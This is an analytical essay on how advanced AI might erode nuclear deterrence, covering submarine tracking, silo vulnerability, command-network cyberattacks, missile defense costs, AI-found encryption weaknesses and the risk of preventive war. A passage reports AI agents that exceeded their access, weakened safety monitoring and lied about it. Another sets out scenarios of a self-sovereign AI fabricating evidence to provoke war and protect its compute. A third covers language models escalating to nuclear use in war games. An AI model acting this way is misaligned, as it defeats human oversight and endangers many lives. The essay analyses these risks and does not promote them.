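Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about an earlier American plan for radar satellites. Li doubted that the satellites could follow Chinese missiles persistently if China took fairly simple precautions, but still considered the missiles vulnerable because the American arsenal was so large. Satellites have improved a great deal since then, but the same precautions are still available. The main danger is that a country might not take them until it knew that someone could see its missile trucks.

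### Silos

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing have undermined the two traditional ways of protecting nuclear forces, hardening and hiding them. Most of the increase in silos' vulnerability came before modern AI.

Further gains in accuracy would matter mainly because they would allow smaller weapons. Pimpale cites Lieber and Press's estimate that a five-kiloton warhead can destroy a hardened silo if half of all shots land within 50 meters. He adds that if half landed within 10 to 15 meters, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on American silos with much larger weapons would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people through fallout alone. Pimpale thinks very small warheads might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which would make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. But bomber bases are also targets,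 and many are closer to cities.

The number of targets is still a serious obstacle. In 2006 Lieber and Press calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy every fixed target in Russia's nuclear forces. The country now has 1,770 deployed. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed, but empty silos increase it, because an attacker that can't tell which silos are loaded would have to target them all. Aiming three warheads at each of China's 320 new silos would take 960, more than half of what the United States has deployed.

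A country may also be able to save its silo-based missiles by launching them before the attack arrives. A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes, but Pimpale estimates that one from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in ten minutes. He doubts that leaders could assess the evidence and order a launch in less than 15 minutes. This weakness already exists, and he considers exploiting it the part of a disarming attack that depends least on AI.

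### Command networks

AI could make the quickest difference to attacks on NC3, because a computer can do all the work of finding flaws in software. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks, and also the hardest to assess. The networks contain old software that almost certainly has flaws, but outsiders cannot know how serious the flaws are or whether an attacker could reach them.

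The value of an attack that delays launch orders depends on which weapons it affects. A missile in a silo may have only minutes to launch before it is hit, so a half-hour delay could let the attacker destroy it. A submarine can retaliate hours or days later, so delaying its orders helps only if the attacker can use the time to find it, which still requires solving the problems of searching the ocean.

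Nuclear powers also build their networks to survive damage. They use several channels with different frequencies and software, and some equipment may not be digital. They keep many systems disconnected from the internet, although the Stuxnet virus showed that malicious software can still reach such systems. Pimpale thinks buried cables could make communication with silos very hard to cut. Submarines and trucks cannot use cables, so he considers their links more vulnerable.

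An attacker would probably have to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. If the victim discovered the intrusion, it might fix the flaw or conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. AI can also help the defender, who has the software and can test the real equipment. But a country with weaker AI would get less help, and repairing an old military system may take much longer than finding a fault in it.

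Some countries have made plans to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Winter-Levy described the Soviet Union's Perimeter system as a way to trigger retaliation automatically, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, the system would first try to contact the General Staff after detecting an attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. An attacker therefore couldn't be sure of preventing a launch by silencing the capital.

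### Missile defense

Missile defense would have to stop any warheads that the other measures missed. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the country against long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. A single surviving submarine could launch far more than 11 warheads. China has no known nationwide missile defense, and Russia's system protects only Moscow.

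Pimpale argues that the main obstacle has been cost and that AI could remove it. An American interceptor costs about $70 million, according to testimony from 2011, and he thinks the price could fall to about $3 million. The table shows what that would mean for a country that wanted at least a 90 percent chance of stopping all 80 warheads from one submarine. It assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently.

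| Chance that one interceptor hits | Decoys per warhead | Interceptors needed | Cost at $70 million each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | None | 720 | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| 90% | None | 240 | $17 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 55% | 10 that look real | 7,920 | $554 billion | $24 billion |
| 90% | 10 that look real | 2,640 | $185 billion | $8 billion |

At the lower price, a large power could afford any of these defenses. Pimpale bases his estimate partly on Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, which he considers a good stand-in for an interceptor's booster. Each launch cost the company about $5.7 million in 2024. He expects cheap AI labor to bring a comparable booster down to $1–2 million, with the rest of the $3 million paying for the device that hits the warhead. Judging by the cost shares of comparable launch companies, free research, administration and sales would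 bring the cost down to $1.8–2.9 million, so his estimate is optimistic but not absurd.

However, each American interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labor. At that price, silos for the largest defense in the table would cost $166 billion, seven times as much as the interceptors. Pimpale suggests putting several interceptors in each battery to spread the cost.

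He also proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch, before they can release warheads and decoys. He estimates the cost at $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. The launch estimate assumes a price of $100 per kilogram on a future reusable rocket. At today's price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launching them would cost $160 billion. Each interceptor would weigh 1,000 kilograms, so a rocket that could lift 100 tons would need 1,000 flights to launch them all.

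The price of the interceptors is even less certain. Pimpale assumes $100,000 each, after considering a 1988 estimate for a similar American project, never built, that works out at roughly $0.9–1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. The Congressional Budget Office's recent estimate for a space-based defense used $22 million per satellite, though that defense needed far fewer satellites.

Even if Pimpale is right about the price, defending against missiles fired together would still be expensive. Most orbiting interceptors are out of range at any moment, so he allows 10,000 for each missile in a group launched from one place. Defending against ten such missiles would cost $20 billion, or $2 billion per missile, which is 20 times the cost of a $100 million missile. The interceptors would work better against trucks, which carry one missile each, than against a fully loaded submarine.

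AI might help to tell real warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable examples to learn from. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals have strong reasons to hide this information, and could even stage missile tests to give an observer's software misleading examples. A laser could instead distinguish objects by their mass. A pulse that vaporizes a thin layer of an object's surface gives it a small push, which moves a light decoy noticeably but hardly affects a heavy warhead. To defeat this test, a decoy would need to weigh much more, leaving the missile less capacity for real warheads. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1980s, but nobody has deployed it.

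Winter-Levy said most experts think missiles have the advantage over defenses, and he recommended a paper by the physicist Laura Grego on how the competition may develop. He cited an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is about three times the Congressional Budget Office's figure for Golden Dome. A country can also bypass missile defenses by using other weapons, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean.

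Cheaper interceptors would still make it easier to stop a few leftover missiles, which is Pimpale's more modest goal. But the attacker would have to build the defenses before the attack, and its rival would see them and could add missiles in response.

### Deception and the limits of computing

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, offers two more general reasons for doubt, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy discussed with 80,000 Hours. One is that AI could improve deception as much as detection. A program could decide where to put decoys, make their movements look natural and plant false signals that agree with one another. Some of the tools already exist. The Russian firm Rubin advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel more than 1,400 kilometers.

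Deception favors the defender because the attacker has to be almost certain that it has seen through every trick, while the defender only has to leave it in serious doubt. But a decoy works only if its designer knows roughly what the enemy's sensors measure. A fake submarine that sounds right may fool sonar but still leave the wrong wake. If an attacker made a secret breakthrough in sensing, the defender could keep trusting decoys designed only for the old sensors.

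Geist also argues that some of the necessary calculations may be too hard for any computer. Matching new detections to known submarines is one example. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten detections with ten submarines, and 13 trillion combinations over two rounds of detections. The number soon exceeds what any machine could check one by one. But programs often find good answers without trying every possibility, and Winter-Levy said he might not go as far as Geist on this point. Stefanick's argument seems more secure, because even a computer that could check every combination would get the wrong answer if its sensors had missed a submarine.

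### What would a fast takeoff speed up?

AI could greatly speed up data analysis, software writing and equipment design, and lower costs wherever skilled office work is expensive. It would do less to speed up construction, launches and sea trials. The table gives Pimpale's estimates of how long the main projects would take with help from advanced AI.

| Project | Side that needs it | Time |
|---|---|---|
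| Covering truck routes and building decoys | Defender | Weeks to months |
| New surveillance satellites | Attacker | At least 1–2 years |
| A network that can find most submarines | Attacker | 2–4 years |
| Defenses against a weakened retaliation | Attacker | 3–5 years |
| New missile submarines | Defender | 5–7 years at best |

On these figures, a defender could not replace its submarines before the attacker was ready. But if it noticed the threat in the first year or two, it could hide its trucks, keep more submarines at sea and add missiles.

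Pimpale's dates for AI itself may be too late. He expected AI to complete tasks lasting several days on its own in the early 2030s, but OpenAI's agents were already finishing some such tasks in 2026. The software for a disarming attack could therefore arrive years before the hardware. He considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty, since much of what employees know about running a factory isn't written down. Once it had robots, a superintelligence might learn to run factories with them and shorten the time needed to build the hardware too.

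The projects that take longest are also the easiest for rivals to see. Better analysis of existing intelligence or a new way to get into a command network would leave no outward sign. A country could also hide the purpose of some hardware. Pimpale suggests, for example, that it might secretly adapt communications satellites, such as Starlink's, to work as part of a radar system.

In the first months of a fast takeoff, the leading country would have much better analysis and cyber weapons but roughly the same satellites, submarines and interceptors as before. That would probably not be enough to disarm the United States or Russia, since either could retaliate with a single submarine that the attacker had missed. It could be enough against a country with few weapons and no submarines on patrol. The conclusion about the United States and Russia would be wrong if existing sensors already recorded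 traces of every submarine and analysts did not know how to recognize them. Stefanick's work suggests that the sensors do not, but he relied on public sources, and the best recordings are secret.

Political obstacles would also remain, because a leader would have to gamble on an attack that nobody could rehearse. An attack would be easiest in peacetime, when missile trucks are in garrison and fewer submarines are at sea, but a leader then has the least reason to risk it. In a crisis a leader has more reason to attack, but by then the trucks have dispersed and more submarines have gone to sea.

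Leaders may also misjudge their own AI systems. Horowitz says people often overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little once it has improved. After a fast takeoff, a government would have had very little time to learn the limits of its new systems, so it might be more confident in a first strike than the evidence justified.

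## Which thresholds might existing frameworks have missed?

Strategists usually consider how an attacker could disarm a nuclear power by finding its weapons, destroying them, cutting them off from their orders or shooting them down. Deterrence also depends on conditions so rarely in doubt that planners seldom list them: secrets last for decades, big weapons programs are hard to hide, nuclear powers can be coerced only so far, only people start wars, and those people have time to think first. AI could weaken any of these conditions, though the evidence ranges from a published mathematical result to little more than a scenario.

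### Secrets that AI could work out

Secrecy protects a nuclear force as much as deep water or thick concrete does. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten how long secrets last, and distinguish social secrets from technological ones. A social secret is a fact about people, such as what ministers said in private about a war plan. A technological secret is a fact about how the world works, such as an algorithm or a physical effect that makes a weapon possible.

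AI could infer social secrets from information that nobody protects. Paul Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) gives the example of car insurers, whose phone apps record a customer's speed and location. An insurer can tell from the driving pattern whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken thinks something similar is happening in the American and Chinese armed forces as they learn to follow mobile targets. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

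Suppose a submarine could be in any of 1,024 patches of ocean. A clue that rules out half of them, such as when the crew's families expect them home, hardly seems worth classifying. But ten independent clues like this would leave only one patch. Officials can classify a combination of individually harmless facts, but only if they think of the combination before an enemy does.

Real clues overlap and are sometimes wrong. If each of the ten clues were right 90 percent of the time, all ten would be right only 35 percent of the time. A navy can also easily defend itself by having captains choose routes at random, which leaves no pattern to find.

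A small example of a guessed secret came up in November 2026. A cryptocurrency executive had learned the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper and wanted to be able to prove this later without revealing it. He posted a cryptographic hash of the title, a short code that anyone can compute from the title but nobody can reverse. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that someone then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. The hash was sound, but the title was too easy to guess. However, the guesser could check each title instantly, whereas an attacker who inferred a submarine's position from supply records and gossip would have to search for the submarine to confirm it.

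Randomness does not protect a technological secret. If a weapon depends on unpublished physics, a rival's AI might discover the same physics independently, and the secret's owner would have no theft to detect. The US government keeps some weapon design details secret indefinitely, which makes sense only if others are unlikely to rediscover them.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

The Anthropic paper is some of the best evidence so far that AI can make discoveries of this kind. It concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers have built codes on this problem because they expect it to be hard even for quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to replace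 older codes that quantum computers threaten.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new attack. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. It matters because of how its difficulty grows. As a simplified illustration, suppose the best earlier attack took 2^n steps, where n measures the size of a repeating structure in the lattice. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the work by 2^256. For an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling raises the work from 2^64 to 2^81 steps, a factor of only about 131,000. Code designers could then no longer gain much safety by increasing n. However, Aaronson points out that the work also grows exponentially with another property of the lattice, its rank. The practical effect may depend heavily on whether someone can improve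 that part of the attack.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the results two weeks before Anthropic published them on November 30. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking the two standards this way would currently take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether that will make real codes easier to break. It advised organizations to keep switching to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources.

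Ryan (2026) similarly wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the findings do not break lattice-based codes. NIST also said on December 3 that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic sounded more worried, telling Reuters that the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both. But some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for codes built on lattices without the repeating structure, so AI research can make codes safer as well as weaker.

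A separate, unpublished discovery may matter more. On December 2, American security agencies said AI companies had reported new findings that affect the security of some codes now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a discovery that was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work. Its chief technology officer would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

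A surprise in lattice codes was unlikely, because cryptographers had spent years looking for attacks before anyone relied on the codes. But the new attack scales much better with n than they had expected or known to be possible. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the agency that secretly invented public-key cryptography, yet it learned of the unpublished discovery from the United States, which had apparently learned of it from AI companies. Intelligence agencies may have known more than they admitted, but according to the public account, private firms made the discovery first.

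The public also knows about these findings only because companies reported them. A government that found a way to read its rival's messages would have strong reason to keep it secret, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence that no such discovery has been made.

None of this shows that AI has come close to breaking nuclear deterrence. Breaking a code could help an attacker attack NC3, but armed forces can avoid public-key cryptography by delivering secret keys by hand. They can also replace a code once they know it is weak. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organizations to keep up with cryptography because it is developing faster than they are used to.

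New codes do not protect messages that a rival has already recorded and may later be able to decrypt. Pruet and colleagues quote NIST's description of this practice as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a navy sent details of a submarine's noise over a link that a rival recorded in 2020, and the rival broke the code in 2030. The navy could change its codes within a few years, but it might have to keep using the submarine for another twenty. It might never learn that the rival could read its old messages.

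### Military research inside a data center

Weapons programs have been visible partly because they needed so many people. Pruet and colleagues observe that dependence on human researchers set the pace of science, made big advances expensive and gave rivals "a measure of transparency". In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

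An automated research program would employ fewer scientists, so rivals would find it harder to notice the program from scientists who stop publishing. A rival can photograph a data center and estimate how much electricity it uses, but the same chips can switch from running a customer service to running research on submarine detection. A government could borrow 2 percent of a large company's chips for such research without any change to the buildings.

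Pruet and colleagues report that private AI investment in the United States was more than $100 billion in 2024, while the Defense Department expected to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Companies are therefore paying for research capacity on a scale comparable to the military's, and a government could use some of it without starting a visible weapons program.

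The encryption findings support this concern, since Anthropic made its discovery with models that outsiders could not use. But the paper's title leaked, which is a reason to doubt the concern. People still have to read an AI system's results, decide what they mean and act on them, and any of those people can leak what they know.

A discovery that needs new hardware would be harder to hide. Pruet and colleagues describe early efforts to use AI to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough, and a navy would still have to make the material and deploy the detectors, which spies might notice.

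A secret discovery may not stay exclusive for long. If one country's AI can find a fact about nature, a rival with similar AI can find it too. A country six months ahead might keep its discovery to itself for only about six months, unless the rival doesn't think to look for it. That could be long enough for an attack that uses only software, but not for one that needs thousands of sensors.

### Power that bypasses nuclear weapons

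A country would not need to disarm its rival if it could get its way by other means. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five problems that AGI could pose for national security, and Mitre presented them to the US Senate the next month. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists sudden "wonder weapons", broader shifts in national power, help for nonexperts who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent parties, and instability from the race for AGI.

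His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so thorough that the victim could not respond in kind. The victim might still respond with nuclear weapons, so the attack would bypass deterrence only if the damage stayed below the level the victim considered worth a nuclear war.

Nuclear powers already tolerate a great deal below that level. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were not high enough to risk a nuclear exchange. The side with the stronger conventional forces usually wins such conflicts, so a country with AGI could win many of them while its rivals' nuclear arsenals stayed intact. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of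 its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

Repeated small losses could add up to a large one. Suppose a government would risk nuclear war to avoid losing 10 percent of everything it values, but not to avoid losing 5 percent. If a rival took 5 percent of what remained each time, the government would have less than half left after 14 rounds, and no single loss would have been large enough to make it risk war. In practice a government would probably notice the pattern and resist earlier, but the danger is that its rival would not know when.

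North Korea is the best evidence that economic superiority has limits. The American economy is roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's. The United States and its allies have tried sanctions, threats and offers of aid for decades, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building more. If a thousandfold economic advantage has not made a poor and isolated country give up its arsenal, AI would probably have to provide a different kind of power, not just more wealth, to make Russia or China give up theirs.

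The comparison has two weaknesses. The United States did not attack North Korea before 2006 either, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and China might have intervened. And although North Korea has kept its government and its weapons, it has little influence over most other countries. A rival's overwhelming industrial lead might leave a larger nuclear power in the same position, safe from invasion but unable to affect much beyond its borders.

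Goldstein and Salib also doubt that AGI could easily neutralize nuclear arsenals, because nuclear weapons are fairly primitive technology, and the first bombs contained no computers. But they expect a country that feared losing its deterrent to take drastic measures. It might build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone keeps canceling the launch. It might also threaten to wreck the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile in place, which no missile defense could prevent. Both measures would make an accidental catastrophe more likely, even if the wonder weapon that the country feared never worked.

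### AI systems that provoke a war

Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately draws two nuclear powers into conflict. They have usually pictured that party as a smaller country or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda (2026) suggests that it could be a "self-sovereign" AI system. Such a system could pay for its own computing without human help and would be hard to shut down because it did not depend on one company's data centers.

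The system could raise the risk of nuclear war without seeking one or having access to any nuclear weapon. In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear powers start to regulate the computing that the AI runs on, and the AI creates a crisis between them to protect its supply. In another, it poses online as an independent expert on one country's missiles. Journalists and intelligence analysts come to trust the account because it has never been wrong, and during a crisis it publishes fake evidence that warheads have moved to a forward base. Even if investigators discovered the AI, a frightened government might conclude that its enemy controlled it.

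OpenAI's published incidents give some idea of how close current systems are to this. Fortune reported that the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. ABC News reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

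These incidents show that agents can exceed their authority and give false accounts of having done so, but not that an AI system can support itself or engineer a political crisis, as Panda's scenarios require. They are better evidence for the simpler danger that a state could mistake an agent's accidental intrusion for a deliberate one. If an American agent accidentally broke into a Russian early-warning contractor, Russia would see an intrusion from the United States and might act without waiting three months for an explanation.

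For decades, human third parties have also had reasons to provoke a nuclear war, but none has succeeded. An AI system that needed working data centers would have more to lose from such a war than many terrorist groups would, though it could misjudge how far a crisis would escalate.

Fake evidence has already appeared in a conflict between nuclear powers. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields spread online, along with AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the material spread faster than any intelligence service could verify it. Neither country used nuclear weapons, and the fighting ended within days. That is mildly reassuring, but the fakes didn't come from a trusted source, whereas Panda's imaginary analyst would have spent years earning a reputation.

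### Decisions faster than people can make them

Theories of deterrence assume that someone weighs the consequences before ordering a nuclear attack. AI could undermine that assumption even if it never had the authority to launch anything. An officer who needs two minutes to check each warning report can keep up with 30 reports an hour. At 40 an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour, and after three hours the officer is an hour behind. A modest increase in the flow of information can therefore turn a human check into a formality. Software could sort the reports, but the officer would then have to trust that it sorted them correctly.

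AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a strong case that no government will let AI decide on a launch. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train such a system, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs. American law calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Political leaders also trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 requests from the Chinese armed forces for AI projects found none that involved nuclear decisions.

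This argument is convincing for ordinary times, but less so for a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders, the situation the Soviet Union designed Perimeter for. Nazir and Imtiaz add that the agreement between Biden and Xi covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons but not the use of AI in the systems that inform it.

It is hard to know what advice AI would give a leader in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes an experiment in which three language models played opposing national leaders in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents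 occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

AI Frontiers repeats a popular claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. That figure is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and demonstrations. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 chose lesser but still extreme actions.

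The models never chose any of the eight available actions that offered a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

These results are a poor forecast of a real crisis. A critic objected in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that the accidents could only escalate the conflict and occurred only after a game had reached the nuclear level. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of those scenarios. The tournament also had no human players for comparison, although Payne cites earlier research in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in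 a simulated US-China crisis. All three companies have since released much stronger models.

The contrast in GPT-5.2's behavior is still a useful warning that a government could test an AI adviser for months in calm conditions and learn little about how it would perform with only minutes to decide. Its own officials would have a similar problem, since few have faced such a decision.

People can also make poor nuclear decisions when all their information is accurate. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical war with Iran. The United States could win on the ground or end the war sooner by striking a city with a nuclear weapon. Support was 31.6 percent for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent for one that would kill 2 million. When researchers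 showed people both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40 percent.

The experiment surveyed members of the public, who are in a very different position from a president with military advisers. But it shows that a list of options can change a decision without containing any false statements. An AI system that prepared the list could therefore have considerable influence while a person formally remained in charge.

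AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide missiles, which use AI to maneuver around sensors and defenses, could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under such time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. A missile from a submarine near the coast can already create a similar deadline without AI, so this is a familiar danger that may become more common.

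### Reasoning about a threshold nobody has named

Bracken writes that people recognize the nuclear dangers of the Cold War but not those of the present, which "will have to be discovered along the way". Nobody can list them all in advance. Anyone who could describe a future scientific discovery in full would already have made it, and governments keep some candidates for such a list secret. Capabilities that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together, as mediocre sensors and mediocre missile defenses might be. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, more than a planner could study carefully.

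It is possible to make a rough estimate of how much a list leaves out. A method named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as

P(new) ≈ n₁/N

Here N is the number of past observations, and n₁ is the number whose kind has appeared only once. Among five Cold War surprises, the early Soviet bomb and the missile gap could count as the same kind, a misjudged Soviet program. The vulnerable bombers, the consequences of multiple warheads and the success of American submarine tracking could each count as a separate kind. Then n₁ is three and N is five, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 60 percent. Five cases are far too few for a reliable figure, and broader categories would lower it. Still, the exercise is a reason to distrust any list of thresholds that doesn't allow for unknown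 ones.

Starting with what deterrence needs is more practical than starting with what AI might invent. To retaliate, a country needs weapons that survive an attack, an order that gets through, leaders who know who attacked them and enough time to decide. Planners can ask what would happen if any of these failed without knowing what would cause the failure. Albert Wohlstetter's team used roughly this method to find the weakness in American bomber bases, by asking how many aircraft would survive an attack. Planners using it would identify false attribution as a danger whether a terrorist group or an AI system was responsible. However, they can examine only the conditions they have thought of.

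An unnamed threshold can also become an excuse for almost anything, because nobody can prove that it does not exist. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, calls the arrival of AGI an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold" but argues that governments should study its consequences anyway, because otherwise the United States could be "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". The possibility of an unknown threshold is a good reason to plan for several kinds of failure and to avoid depending on a single code, sensor or type of weapon, but justifying an attack on a particular rival would require evidence about what that rival can do.

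## Could fear of a threshold start a war before one is crossed?

A government may consider attacking a rival without proof that the rival is close to a threshold. In the late 1940s, before the Soviet Union had a nuclear weapon, some Americans wanted a preventive war against it. AI could create a similar fear, even if the feared capability never arrived. Whether that fear led to war would depend largely on how fast power seemed to be shifting and whether the leading country could make promises its rival believed.

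### Why promises may not be enough

War destroys things both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. Even if both sides prefer a deal to war, one side has no reason to accept it if the other will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

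Suppose two countries dispute something worth 10 units a year. Each values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit this year, so the whole stream is worth 100 units today. If they fight, the winner keeps everything. One country is declining, and its chance of winning is 80 percent now but only 20 percent from next year on. It would also lose 10 units by fighting, so fighting now is worth 80 − 10 = 70 units to it.

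Next year, fighting will be worth 20 − 10 = 10 to the declining country, so the stronger rival can avoid a war by offering just that. The most the rival can hand over this year is the full 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10 + (0.9 × 10) = 19 to the declining country, far less than the 70 it expects from fighting now. The rival would promise more, since it would also suffer in a war, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep its word. The declining country therefore attacks, even though the two governments agree about their chances and neither has hidden anything.

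Fearon's general condition for such a war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and c is the declining country's cost of war, measured in years' worth of the stakes. In the example, the left side is 0.52 and the right side is 0.01. (The formula holds only while war is cheap enough that the stronger rival still has to leave its opponent something.)

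A 60-point shift leads to war if it happens in one year, but the two countries could manage it without war over twenty. If the declining country lost three percentage points a year, fighting next year would be worth 67 to it, or about 60 today. It would need 9.7 to make waiting as good as fighting, and the rival could give it that much out of this year's 10. If it expected to lose more than about 3.3 points in the first year, even all 10 would not be enough.

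The two countries can manage faster shifts in power without fighting when war would do more harm. If the harm to the declining country were 40 instead of 10, its rival could compensate it for a loss of up to 6.7 points in the first year. At 70 or more, the country would not fight however fast it was losing power, because fighting would be worth no more than the 10 its rival could hand over immediately. The harm from a nuclear war might be 1,000 on this scale. A rational government would start one only if it expected to lose something comparable by waiting, such as its own survival, or thought it could escape most of the damage.

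That protection is weaker against smaller attacks. Suppose sabotaging a rival's AI program would preserve the present balance, worth 80 to the declining country, while doing nothing would leave it with 10. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000, sabotage that was certain to work would be worth up to a 7 percent risk of war, and sabotage that worked half the time would be worth up to 3.5 percent. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war might still take such a risk.

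Fearon stresses that a declining country in this position attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an invasion later. He also doubts that this fear often causes war by itself. In 1914, German leaders worried about growing Russian power and were willing to risk a wide war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

A large advantage in striking first can produce a similar problem. If that advantage outweighs the combined losses both sides would suffer in a war, neither can trust the other to keep to a settlement. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism underlies this case, preventive war, and disputes over concessions that would change the balance of power. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. A country asked to hand over AI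 chips in exchange for peace might refuse for the same reason.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that superintelligence would make the commitment problem especially severe. A country that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear. The essay estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. If it did, its rivals could not rely on promises it had made beforehand.

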